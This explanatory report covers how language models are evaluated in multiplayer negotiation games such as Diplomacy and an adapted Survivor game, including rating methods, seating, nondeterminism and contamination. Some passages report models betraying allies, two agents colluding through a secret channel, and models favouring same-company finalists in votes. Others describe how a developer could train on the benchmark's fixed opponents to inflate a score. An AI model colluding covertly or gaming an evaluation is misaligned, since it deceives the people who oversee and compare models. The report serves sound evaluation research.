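
| Model | Average Game Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
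| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The margins look like 95% intervals, because treating them that way reproduces the p-value of 0.79 for the gap between o3 and Kimi K2. If they are, the games don't show a clear difference among the first six models. Even the 3.1-point gap between o3 and Llama 3.3 70B would have a p-value of about 0.13. The difference between the top group and the bottom five is real.

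The scores correlate at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark works. The correlation might equally mean that beating six weak opponents depends more on general competence than on skill at diplomacy.

Weak opponents can raise or lower a model's score. They inflate the score of a bully because they don't punish threats and stabs that a strong player would. But they may depress the score of a model whose strength is building alliances. If France talks Italy into supporting the attack on Munich and Italy then writes an invalid order, France gets nothing for its persuasion. The six opponents are also copies of one model, so a trick that works on one of them probably works on all six.

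GPT-5 mini's results suggest how much the choice of opponents matters. In He and colleagues' tournament, it and GPT-4o led the overall ranking. The other eight models were GPT-4o-mini and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. In Kaggle's Werewolf games, GPT-5 mini came last against seven models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the first ranking covers many games and the second only Werewolf, but the strength of the opponents is the most likely explanation for the difference.

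Duffy and colleagues noticed that Kimi K2 both did worse and behaved differently against stronger players. Playing France, it bullied Italy, played by Devstral-Small, into pulling back its armies and then invaded. In another game, Kimi K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. In autumn 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi K2 agreed, although it could still have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople, moved on Ankara and had eliminated Turkey by autumn 1905. As it was being eliminated, Kimi K2 politely accepted defeat and passed o3 information about Italy's plans.

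Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi K2 adapts to the strength of its opponents, but two games are weak evidence for that. Kimi K2 was in a strong position in one game and under attack in the other, and a player about to lose territory near Sevastopol to Russia has reasons to be polite whoever is playing Russia. Their standard prompts also name the powers but not the models playing them, so Kimi K2 would have had to judge o3 by its messages and moves. Critical state analysis, which replays one chosen moment many times, could settle the question. Researchers could keep the autumn 1903 board, have Devstral-Small play Russia, and see whether Turkey still gives up Constantinople.

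### Cycles and kingmakers

Suppose one model keeps its alliances, a second joins alliances and breaks them late, and a third never relies on an ally. The betrayer beats the loyal model. The third model beats the betrayer because it never leaves a border open, but it loses to the loyal model because only the loyal model can find a partner. These results are non-transitive, so no single ranking describes them.

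With seven players, the ranking of two models can also reverse when the other players change. Model A may finish ahead of model B at one table and behind it at another only because the researcher replaced a third player with one that always attacks the early leader.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) summarises earlier theory suggesting that, in two-player games, cycles are most common among players of middling strength and results against a single opponent are an unreliable guide to ability. In Kaggle's two-player poker tournament, for example, GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any of the other nine models, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Anyone who had used Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the fixed opponent would have overestimated GPT-5 mini's ability at poker.

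A cycle in a small tournament may be due to chance. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles when they compared every pair of models over 31,472 games of Werewolf, but samples of only 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each.

Kingmaking, in which a losing player helps decide who wins, affects ratings differently. Turkey's parting gift to Russia was a small example. If losers choose whom to help at random, this adds noise that averages out over many games. But if they tend to favour a certain kind of model, that model's rating rises for reasons that have little to do with its play.

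Two allied players can favour each other from the first turn. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, in which two players adopted a secret channel. The pair exchanged about 60 messages per game and used them to choose targets outside their alliance. Diplomacy allows private pacts, but two copies of one model may find it easier to form an alliance than other players do because they share habits. It is therefore safer to allow each model only one seat per game.

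### Turning finishing places into ratings

Elo compares two players at a time. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to a whole table. Its name comes from Plackett and Luce, who worked independently, and researchers have used it on horse races, according to *PMAT* (2025). Each player has a strength, which is a positive number, and

chance of finishing first = own strength ÷ sum of all strengths at the table

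The winner is then removed, and the same formula gives each remaining player's chance of finishing second, and so on down to last place. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares this to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back.

Take four players with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10.

| Player | Strength | Chance of first place | Chance of second place |
|---|---|---|---|
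| A | 4 | 40% | 31.6% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 30.8% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 24.1% |
| D | 1 | 10% | 13.5% |

If A wins, the remaining strengths add up to 6, so B has a 3/6 chance of coming second. If B takes it, C beats D with a chance of 2/3. The chance of the exact order A, B, C, D is therefore

4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 13.3%

and the reverse order has a chance of about 1%. In practice the researcher knows the finishing orders and not the strengths, so a program searches for the strengths that best explain the results. A win over strong opponents raises a rating more than a win over weak ones.

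For Diplomacy, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as finishing second, and scoring rules differ on this. The model also doesn't account for margins, so 17 centres against 16 counts the same as 17 against one.

The more serious weakness of Plackett–Luce is its assumption that the ratio between two players' chances of winning stays the same whoever else is at the table. If a newcomer, E, with strength 5 replaces D, the total strength rises to 14. A's chance of winning falls to 28.6% and B's to 21.4%, so A remains exactly 4/3 as likely to win as B. But if E allies with B in every game, the ratio changes, and no single pair of strengths for A and B can describe both tables.

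### Agent Island

The largest mixed table of this kind is in *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), which adapts the television show *Survivor* into a language-model game with no board. Each game has seven players, all different models drawn at random from a pool and identified to one another only by meaningless labels such as "PXBB".

There are five elimination rounds. In each, every player in turn picks another for a private conversation. Everyone then makes a public speech about why they should stay, and the remaining players vote in secret to eliminate someone. Ties are broken at random. After each round, all players, including those already eliminated, update their notes. When two players are left, each makes a final speech, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner.

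Kingmaking is thus part of the rules. A player who betrays others to reach the final has to ask them for their votes, whereas in Diplomacy the victims of a successful stab may have no way to retaliate. Because there are no armies to move, a win is also better evidence than a win at Diplomacy that a player can persuade others, or at least other models.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and published the results in May 2026. The rating uses only the winner of each game, which is the first step of the Plackett–Luce model. GPT-5.5 came first with a strength of 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), ahead of GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 2.86. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while a player equal to its opponents would win 14%. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is very unlikely to be luck, but GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5.3 Codex could easily be.

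A raw win rate means little without a list of the opponents, because the same model wins more often at a weak table. Given these strengths, GPT-5.5 should win 5.64 ÷ 11.64, or 48%, of games against six opponents of strength 1, but about 28% against the six models ranked just below it.

Some models played very few games (one played a single game and another played five) because Murphy dropped models that were too weak, unreliable or expensive. Their ratings are therefore almost no evidence of how well they play.

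Murphy then checked whether the eliminated players favoured finalists from their own company when voting. In games whose two finalists came from different companies, a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist from its own company than voters from other companies were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models. The estimates for Google (10.4), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) were also positive, but none of these is statistically significant on its own.

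This favouritism may have helped OpenAI's models reach the top places, since the pool contained many of them and the voters often included other OpenAI models. It can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.2, since both had the same related models in the pool. Murphy acknowledges that the finding undermines the rating method, which assumes that a model's strength doesn't depend on who else is playing.

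The models favoured their relatives without knowing who they were, perhaps because they recognised a familiar style or preferred speeches like the ones they would have written. Models do differ enough in style to be told apart. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, let several models post on a simulated social network and could identify the model from its choice of words 92% of the time. They used statistical analysis, so the result doesn't prove that models can identify each other this way.

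Players notice each other's wording. In a game that Murphy reprints, one player pointed out that two others were using the same odd phrases, such as "disclosure-policing", and accused them of forming a bloc. The two had coordinated. They and a third player voted the accuser out, and one of the pair won. Two copies of the same model might sound just as alike without having agreed on anything.

### Who sits where, and under what name

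Diplomacy's powers are unequal enough to hide the difference between two models. In the games among copies of CICERO, France averaged 2.8 more centres than Russia. Duffy and colleagues had every model play France, which makes the comparison fair but limits it to that power. Assigning powers at random is fair on average, though in 20 games some model will probably draw Austria far too often.

Two-player contests even out unequal starting positions by having the players swap sides and play again. In Kaggle's poker contest, the players replay each sequence of hands with the seats and cards swapped. *PieArena* (2026), which tests models at two-party negotiation, has each pair of models play six runs, then six more with the roles swapped. Each model speaks first in half of the runs.

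Seven players have 5,040 possible seatings, but a balanced schedule needs only 42 games. Number the models from 0 to 6 and the powers likewise. For each game take a multiplier *a* from 1 to 6 and a shift *b* from 0 to 6, and give model *m* the power numbered

*a* × *m* + *b*

subtracting 7 until the result is below 7. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, for instance, model 0 gets power 3, model 1 gets power 5 and model 2 gets power 0. Over all 42 combinations, every model plays every power six times, and any two models meet once in each possible pair of seats. The second property matters because of neighbours. A model that always sat next to a pushover like Turkey in 1903 would look stronger than it is.

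When the pool is too large for a complete schedule, as Agent Island's is, the researcher can seat models at random and adjust the formula for the seat. The formula then multiplies each model's strength by a factor for the power it plays, which the program estimates from the same games.

Roytburg and Ippolito similarly rotated their models, so that each persona on the network ran on different models across runs. Agents running gpt-oss-20b drew 1.42 times their fair share of comments regardless of persona. In runs with two models, the model accounted for 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona for 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. The four-model runs left out one of the five models, which may explain part of the change. Still, a Diplomacy experiment that gave each model its own fixed character could not separate the two influences.

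Experiments also differ in whether players know who they are facing. Kaggle's poker prompt shows the opponent's name, so a model knows it is playing "Claude Sonnet 4.5" and can act on whatever it learned about that model in training. Names could do more harm in a seven-player game, because the other six players have a reason to gang up on a model they know is the favourite. Hiding the names removes that reason, but players may still recognise a model by the style of its messages. A researcher could measure how much the names matter by playing the same seatings with true names, with no names, and with names swapped between players. If Devstral-Small is attacked more when it is labelled "o3", the other players are reacting to o3's reputation.

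## Running enough games and making the result repeatable

Rotating models through the seats removes one source of luck from a comparison, but many others remain. Even if the same seven models start from the same opening position with the same prompts, France may win one game and be eliminated by 1908 in the next.

If a model wins 9 games out of 10, a reader will want to know whether that would happen again. This can mean three things. An exact rerun could produce identical messages and orders. A new set of games could produce about the same win rate, even though the individual games differ. Or another team, using its own harness and prompts, could reach the same conclusion about which model plays better. Exact reruns are mainly useful for finding bugs. Most readers of a benchmark care about the averages and the conclusion.

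| What varies | Can the same game happen again? | Will the averages hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The random choice of words | No | Yes, over enough games |
| Rounding, which depends on how busy the server is | No | Mostly |
| The model behind a name | No | Only by luck |
| A default setting, such as how long the model thinks | No | Not necessarily |
| The harness or the prompt | No | Often not |
| The model's availability, once the company retires it | No | Nobody can check |

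### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical replies to the same request. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a large open-weight model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies.

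Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the nondeterminism to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes many requests together, and the number of requests affects how its chips divide up the sums. The message that a model playing France sends to Italy can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

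The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token is picked when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The replies differed from that word on.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its replies varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of the two models that don't reason at length varied by less than 2 points. With 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit, accuracy on that test didn't vary. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not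 Precision-Invariant* that switching between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware changed the replies to between 49% and 100% of prompts.

In Diplomacy, the length of a model's output can affect the result as much as its wording. A model that happens to generate several thousand extra reasoning tokens could exceed Duffy and colleagues' 30-second limit and lose its turn.

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can avoid most of this with software that adds numbers in the same order no matter how many requests arrive. With that software, all 1,000 replies in the Thinking Machines test were identical. *GYROval* estimates that it reduces speed by roughly a third and notes that companies selling access to their models don't currently guarantee identical replies.

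Exact repetition is rarely worth that much trouble, and temperature zero can distort the result. Suppose the model playing Italy supports France in 60% of games under random sampling, and the decision depends on a single token. At temperature zero it would support France nearly every time, and an observer would conclude that Italy was completely loyal. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with many runs and error bars when resources allow.

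Server variation also affects play under random sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that it shifts token probabilities, hardly at all when they are near 0% or 100% but noticeably when they are between 20% and 80%. A model that is undecided about betraying an ally is therefore more affected than one with a clear preference. But the shifts were similar in size across models, so they are unlikely to explain a large gap in a ranking.

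### How one message changes a war

In the harness described earlier, each power writes messages three times per turn, then a summary, then its orders. That makes 35 replies per turn for seven powers, and about 1,750 in a game that runs to the end of 1925 with nobody eliminated. If each reply had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out differently, two runs would match from start to finish 17% of the time.

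Each difference can also cause others. Suppose France asks for support into Munich, and Italy answers "Agreed" in one run and "Agreed, if Austria stays out of Tyrolia" in another. In the second run, France writes to Austria to make sure it will. This tells Austria that Italy's army in Tyrolia matters, so Austria attacks it, which cuts the support. France ends the year without Munich and builds one fewer unit. Germany labels France an enemy, and the harness repeats that label in Germany's prompts for years of play. By 1904, the two games may have different alliances.

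Many changes in wording have no such effect, because different messages can lead to the same orders. A researcher can measure how quickly games drift apart by running pairs of games from identical starts and recording the first turn on which the boards differ. If most pairs separate within two or three game years, a striking episode late in a single game is only anecdotal evidence.

### When the model changes or disappears

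Average results can be repeatable despite this randomness, but only if the model stays the same. OpenAI will shut down o3, the highest scorer in the 2025 benchmark, on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o, which judged the promises in the same study, on January 14, 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Duffy and colleagues also ran, as retired in June 2026, about thirteen months after their release.

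OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. Duffy and colleagues' paper took about seven months to go from first version to conference publication, longer than any of these minimums. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models for comparative studies when it retires them. It has committed to preserving the models and hopes to make them publicly available again.

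Losing access to the model used as a judge can do more damage than losing access to one used as a player. Once GPT-4o is unavailable, nobody can measure a new model's betrayal rate with the same judge, so a difference from the 2025 figures could come from the judge or from the player. Keeping every message solves this, because a new judge can then relabel the old games along with the new ones. The name "GPT-4o" is also imprecise, since OpenAI lists two dated versions.

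Requests for a retired Claude model return an error, but Google has sometimes sent requests for an old model to a newer one, so the researcher's code keeps working. According to Google's changelog, the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro began pointing to the May preview on May 6, 2025, and both pointed to the final version from June 26. Duffy and colleagues list the May preview among their models, and after that date even a request for it by its full dated name went to a different model. In March 2026 Google also redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Kaggle used to balance its Werewolf rules, and that October it did the same with two Flash models. Google announced these changes, but a researcher who didn't read the announcements would not have noticed them.

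Since September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so new users can't check through Google's service whether Gemini 2.5 Flash keeps more promises than its rivals.

Settings change too. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a recent Gemini model with four levels of thinking, the second highest being the default. If a paper reports only "default settings", readers have to find out what the default was when the games were run. Companies may also hide a model's full reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model plays worse because it misjudged the board or because it now thinks for less time. The option to set temperature is disappearing. Google deprecated it in July 2026, and the version of Anthropic's interface released that October rejects any request that sets it.

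A team can protect a comparison from some of these changes by alternating the two conditions from the first day, which spreads any change over both. If it instead plays all its baseline games in April and all its games with a new prompt in May, and the model name is redirected to a different model in between, any resulting difference in play will look like an effect of the prompt.

### How many games are enough

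Suppose a model wins 30% of its games, and a researcher wants to know whether a new prompt raises that to 50%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. With win rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p, the number of games needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

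For 30% and 50%, the numerator is about 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, which gives 93 games per condition, or 186 in all.

The cost of a game depends on the model. In 2025, Duffy and colleagues paid $15 for 20 games with Mistral-Small, or 75 cents a game, and $250 for 20 games with o3, or $12.50 a game.

| Real improvement in win rate | Games per condition | Both conditions with Mistral-Small | Both conditions with o3 |
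|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 356 | $534 | $8,900 |
| 30% to 50% | 93 | $140 | $2,325 |
| 30% to 60% | 42 | $63 | $1,050 |
| 30% to 70% | 24 | $36 | $600 |

These prices are for one tested model playing against six cheap opponents. Using newer models in every seat can cost far more. Patel's Clocktower contest cost about $52 per game in late 2026, and at that rate 186 games would cost nearly $10,000.

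With 20 games per condition, a real rise in win rate from 30% to 50% would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. At these win rates, a difference has to be about seven wins in 20, or 35 points, to be significant, so a significant result would also make the real 20-point gain look nearly twice as large.

The 2% figure given earlier for Devstral-Small's jump from 3 wins in 10 to 9 in 10 comes from Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the wins at least this unevenly. The 12 wins can be distributed over the 20 games in 125,970 ways. The baseline gets three wins or fewer in 1,245 of these and nine or more in another 1,245, which together make up 2.0% of the total.

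That is reasonable evidence that the prompt helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The observed gain is 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 17 to 81, so the prompt could have improved play modestly or turned a weak player into one that nearly always wins.

Scores provide more information than wins, but the number of games needed depends on how much the players' scores vary. Judging by the published margins, it would take about 106 games each to distinguish two models as variable as o3 and Kimi K2 if their true averages differed by three points. For GPT-4.1 nano and Mistral Small 3.2, whose scores barely varied, 11 would be enough.

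### A thousand messages are not a thousand experiments

The hundreds of messages and dozens of turns in a game aren't independent, so counting them instead of games would overstate the sample size. If France and Italy go to war in 1903, France may break ten promises to Italy over the next few years because of that one quarrel.

Suppose a study collects 50 promises from each of eight games, 400 in total. If ρ is the correlation between promises in the same game, the 400 are worth only

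400 ÷ (1 + 49ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, that is 37. A researcher who treats all 400 as independent will report an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

The simplest remedy is to treat each game as one observation. The researcher calculates one betrayal rate per game and compares the eight rates for one model with the eight for another. This method uses every promise, but having more promises in each game can't make up for having too few games.

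Playing more games doesn't show how the results would change with another harness, either. The researcher can partly test this without adding games by playing half of each model's 93 games with a second, independently written prompt. The overall comparison still uses all 93 games per model, and the roughly 46 games with each prompt are enough to detect a large reversal in the ranking but not a small one.

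### Replaying one turn

Critical state analysis avoids much of the expense of running full games by replaying a single moment. For example, a researcher could use it to test whether an apology from France wins Italy's help against Munich.

1. Save the position just before the talks: the board, the earlier messages, and every player's diary, goals and labels for the other powers.
2. Make two versions that differ in one respect. In one, France's prompt includes an instruction to apologise for an earlier attack, and in the other it doesn't.
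3. Run the talks and the orders for that one turn, record what happened, and go back to the saved position. Duffy and colleagues repeat this between 30 and 120 times.
4. Count an outcome chosen in advance, such as whether Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support the attack.
5. Compare the two shares.

If Italy gives its support in 36 of 120 replays without the apology and 60 of 120 with it, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 32. Thirty replays per version would likely be enough to detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 30% to 65%.

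Duffy and colleagues estimate that replaying a single turn many times takes about 1/80 of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games to 1930, and that an experiment with 120 replays costs under $10. The method only works if the model's output varies between replays, since a perfectly repeatable model at temperature zero would produce the same turn 120 times.

Replays work well for testing prompts, checking whether models write legal orders and comparing ways of making a request, but not for studying anything that develops over several game years. A lie that wins Italy's support this spring may leave France without allies in 1906, but the replay ends before anyone can retaliate. It also ends too early to show whether capturing Munich makes France more likely to win. As a compromise, each copy can run for two or three more game years, which costs several times as much to run but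 gives the other players time to respond.

Comparing models this way also means that one model can inherit another's promises and diary. If Kimi K2 played France up to the saved moment and o3 then takes over, o3 might break a promise that it would never have offered.

The choice of position can bias the result even when every replay is fair. The persuasion study, for example, made every other power hostile to Turkey, and what works there may not work on a less hostile neighbour. Choosing a position because something dramatic happened there can also bias the result. If a researcher picks the turn on which a model betrayed its ally, the betrayal was probably partly due to chance, and the replays will tend to show fewer betrayals than the original game suggested.

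Replaying one position 120 times gives a precise estimate for that position only. Suppose a model's true betrayal rate averages 50% across positions, with a standard deviation of 20 points. An estimate from one position will typically miss that average by about 20 points, no matter how many replays the researcher runs. Replaying twelve positions ten times each takes the same 120 replays and reduces the typical error to about 7 points. Choosing the positions by a rule set in advance, such as taking the spring 1904 position from each of twelve games, stops the researcher from picking the most exciting ones.

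### A checklist for repeat runs

- Record the full dated name of every model, including judges and opponents, and the date of each game. Where the company's reply includes the version that produced it, save that too, because a request for one model may go to another.
- Write down every setting, including the ones left at their defaults: temperature if it exists, thinking level and maximum reply length.
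- Keep the complete logs. Besides the prompts, they should contain the unedited replies, any reasoning the company provides, the errors and the final orders, so that others can still analyse the games after the original models have gone.
- Report every game started, including those that crashed. Long games and slow models fail more often, so leaving out failures can flatter a model that times out whenever its position becomes complicated.
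- Fix the main outcome, the number of games and the statistical test before the first game. A researcher who checks the results five times along the way and stops at the first significant one raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Searching for differences afterwards is just as risky. The 2025 ranking of twelve models contains 66 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about three pairs would still differ significantly.
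- Include an open-weight model as a fixed reference, and save its files, the software version, the number format and the type of chip. Duffy and colleagues' Devstral-Small opponents are useful for this reason, since anyone with a copy can still run them after o3 shuts down. Replaying the reference games before each new study will show whether the harness has changed.

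## Checking whether the model already knows the game

A model that wins reliably over hundreds of games may be a good negotiator, or its training data may contain material that raises its score without giving it the skill under test. This second possibility, contamination, is a real worry in Diplomacy because players have written so much about the game.

### What a model may have read

The Diplomacy rulebook and decades of articles about openings, alliances and tournament scoring are on the web. There is no good count of the articles, but the archives of finished games are easier to measure.

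| Archive | Games | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Paquette and colleagues: people, used for DipNet | 156,468 | None |
| Bakhtin and colleagues: people, used for CICERO | 40,408 | Nearly 13 million |
| *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*: people | 4,000 | Included |
| Peskov and colleagues: people | 12 | 17,289 |
| Murphy: models playing Agent Island | 999 | Included, with reasons for votes |

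Some of these overlap, since the 4,000 games come from the same corpus Meta used. Outsiders usually can't tell which a model has read. Paquette and colleagues required anyone who wanted their data to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the website webDiplomacy licensed the 4,000 games to the researchers. Those restrictions make wholesale copying less likely, though a company gathering web pages might have collected some of the same games elsewhere.

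Logs of models playing are much easier to get. Murphy's are free to download and show which model was behind every player. The log excerpted in the paper runs to about 221,000 characters, so 999 like it would contain roughly 220 million. Duffy and colleagues also published their prompts and game data. A model trained in 2026 could have been trained on records of how earlier models bargained and which speeches won votes.

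### Expertise or cheating

Knowing the rules is ordinary expertise, and some tests depend on the model having it. For example, the standard prompts in Duffy and colleagues' paper explain how to write an order but not how the game resolves an attack.

Current models only partly know the rules. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a board and every player's orders, without a map, and asked for the next board. With low reasoning effort, the model got the whole board right 40.5% of the time, but only 10.1% of the time on movement turns, when orders can conflict. A program that assumed every order would succeed scored 4.8% on those turns. So GPT-6 Sol knew something about resolving conflicts but usually got at least one detail wrong.

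Human tournament players study standard openings, and knowing them is a legitimate form of expertise for a model too. It matters only if the researcher wants to claim that the model worked out its strategy during the game, because an opening copied from an article would look the same as one the model had reasoned out. Duffy and colleagues come close to this claim when they conclude that strategic reasoning emerges from language modelling without special training.

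Remembering a particular game helps a model little in live play, because the other players soon do something different. Memorisation is a serious problem when the test consists of archived games. In the Carnegie Mellon study of negotiation tactics, for example, a model that had memorised the original human replies could have repeated them and looked very human.

Training on the test's own prompts and opponents comes closest to cheating. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark never changes the seat or the opponents, and anyone can download the opponent model, Devstral-Small. A developer could run thousands of practice games in that setting and raise a model's score without making it better at playing Austria or facing stronger players. There is no sign that anyone has done this to climb the ranking, but it is feasible, since Yan and colleagues have openly trained a model in an adapted version of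 the harness. Such training is legitimate research, but ranking the resulting model against others that had never practised would be misleading.

### Does an open-ended game prevent contamination?

Duffy and colleagues count it among Diplomacy's advantages that the game is too open-ended to solve from memory. They also suggest that models hold their units so often because the training data contain little Diplomacy strategy. Both statements could be true, since reading about a game can help a player even when there is no solution to memorise. But if models would have held less often after training on more strategy articles, the benchmark partly measures what each model has read.

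Chess is a good test of the argument from open-endedness because it has far too many positions to memorise. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 500 positions of each of three kinds. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The table shows how often two models proposed an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings.

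| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Reached by ten random moves from each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in all three rows, so a model that had fully learned them should not break them more often on an unfamiliar board. Bad notation affected 14.4% of Claude's answers and explains some of its errors, but Gemini hardly ever made that mistake and shows the same pattern. Familiarity can therefore help a lot even in a game that nobody can memorise. Every standard game of Diplomacy also starts from the same position on the same map.

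It is less clear that missing strategy articles explain the passive play. More forceful prompts cut Mistral-Small's holds by more than half, but they may have supplied missing knowledge or just got the model to act on what it already knew. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test built from adventure games, GPT-4o showed that it knew about a situation in one game, then failed to take the corresponding action when it played. A researcher could check for the same gap in Diplomacy by showing a model a position outside the game and asking whether the army in Munich should hold. If the model correctly explains why the army should attack, but orders it to hold when playing, more strategy articles probably wouldn't help.

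### What live opponents do and don't prevent

Murphy argues that Agent Island limits contamination because players face other adaptive agents instead of a fixed set of tasks. This is true for stored answers, since no transcript contains the correct reply to a message that another player has just written.

A model can still bring a learned opening to a live game and play it before anyone has had a chance to adapt. It can also bring a learned way of talking. When Kimi K2 threatened Italy in Duffy and colleagues' games, it offered to discuss a "DMZ in the Alps". Human Diplomacy players use the same abbreviation for a demilitarised zone, and it doesn't appear in the printed prompts. Kimi K2 may have learned it from human players, but it could equally have learned it from the news.

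Players can also pick up stock phrases during a game. In the Agent Island game that Murphy excerpts, five players make speeches in the third round. The first doesn't use the word "auditable", but the next four all do, mostly to praise their own conduct. It is an odd word for a game modelled on *Survivor*. They may have learned this style in training, or copied it from the first player to use it. Replaying the round without letting the players read each other's speeches would help distinguish these explanations.

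Devstral-Small is a live opponent, but its weights never change, so a trick that works against it this year will also work next year. Using new opponents would fix that, but it would make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

### Five checks

No published study appears to have run the following checks on language models as players of Diplomacy, although a few experiments come close.

| Check | Result that suggests prior knowledge | Another explanation |
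|---|---|---|
| Compare first-year orders with human openings | The model's openings closely match popular human ones, including arbitrary details | Those openings are popular because they are good |
| Rename the provinces and powers | The model plays much worse under the new names | Unfamiliar names make the text harder to follow |
| Change the map or starting units | The model still writes orders that suit the old board | It misread the new board |
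| Continue archived games from before and after the training cut-off | It predicts the older games much better | People played differently in the newer games |
| Run the same changes on a program trained for Diplomacy | The language model's play falls off much more | The trained program gets information the model doesn't |

**Openings.** A researcher with access to the human archive can count how often people chose each set of opening orders, then have the model open a few hundred games and compare. A single match is weak evidence that the model already knew the opening. For example, Yan and colleagues trained a model that planned to move France's army from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseille. Paquette and colleagues use the same support order to illustrate their notation, so the model could have learned it from a research paper. It could also have learned it through practice, or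 worked it out from the fact that two French armies can reach Burgundy.

But strong players don't always arrive at human habits. Dharna and colleagues report that Diplodocus, Meta's no-press program, repeatedly found strategies that experienced people would usually avoid. If a model's openings closely match human ones for all seven powers, that is therefore fairly good evidence that it learned from people. The researcher should run this check without messages, because when players can negotiate, an opening may reflect a deal with a neighbour.

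One check is to replace the name of every province and power with an invented word while keeping the borders and rules the same. The model should get a full list of neighbouring provinces under both sets of names. Otherwise the new names also take away useful and legitimate knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is near Burgundy.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of tests based on video games, found that models scored higher in a courtroom game the more their wording resembled transcripts that fans had posted online. The link disappeared after the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason explicitly. They made all three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much masking names would have achieved alone.

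A disguise may also fail to hide the game. Murphy cites earlier work showing that paraphrase and translation are not enough to prevent contamination, and a game with seven powers and 34 supply centres is easy to recognise under any names. *OmniGameArena* (2026) tests for recognition by showing a model screenshots and asking it to name the game and describe how it works. Models easily recognised the games in older benchmarks, but not newly built ones. The same question would work with a text description of the disguised board. If the model answers "Diplomacy", an unchanged score is no evidence of how it would play an unfamiliar game.

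A small change to the starting position is enough to catch a model reciting openings. Suppose France starts with an army in Brest instead of a fleet. The usual move from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic is now illegal, because armies can't enter the sea. A model that orders it anyway, in game after game, is probably following a remembered opening. The researcher can first ask the model which unit is in Brest, to rule out a misreading of the board.

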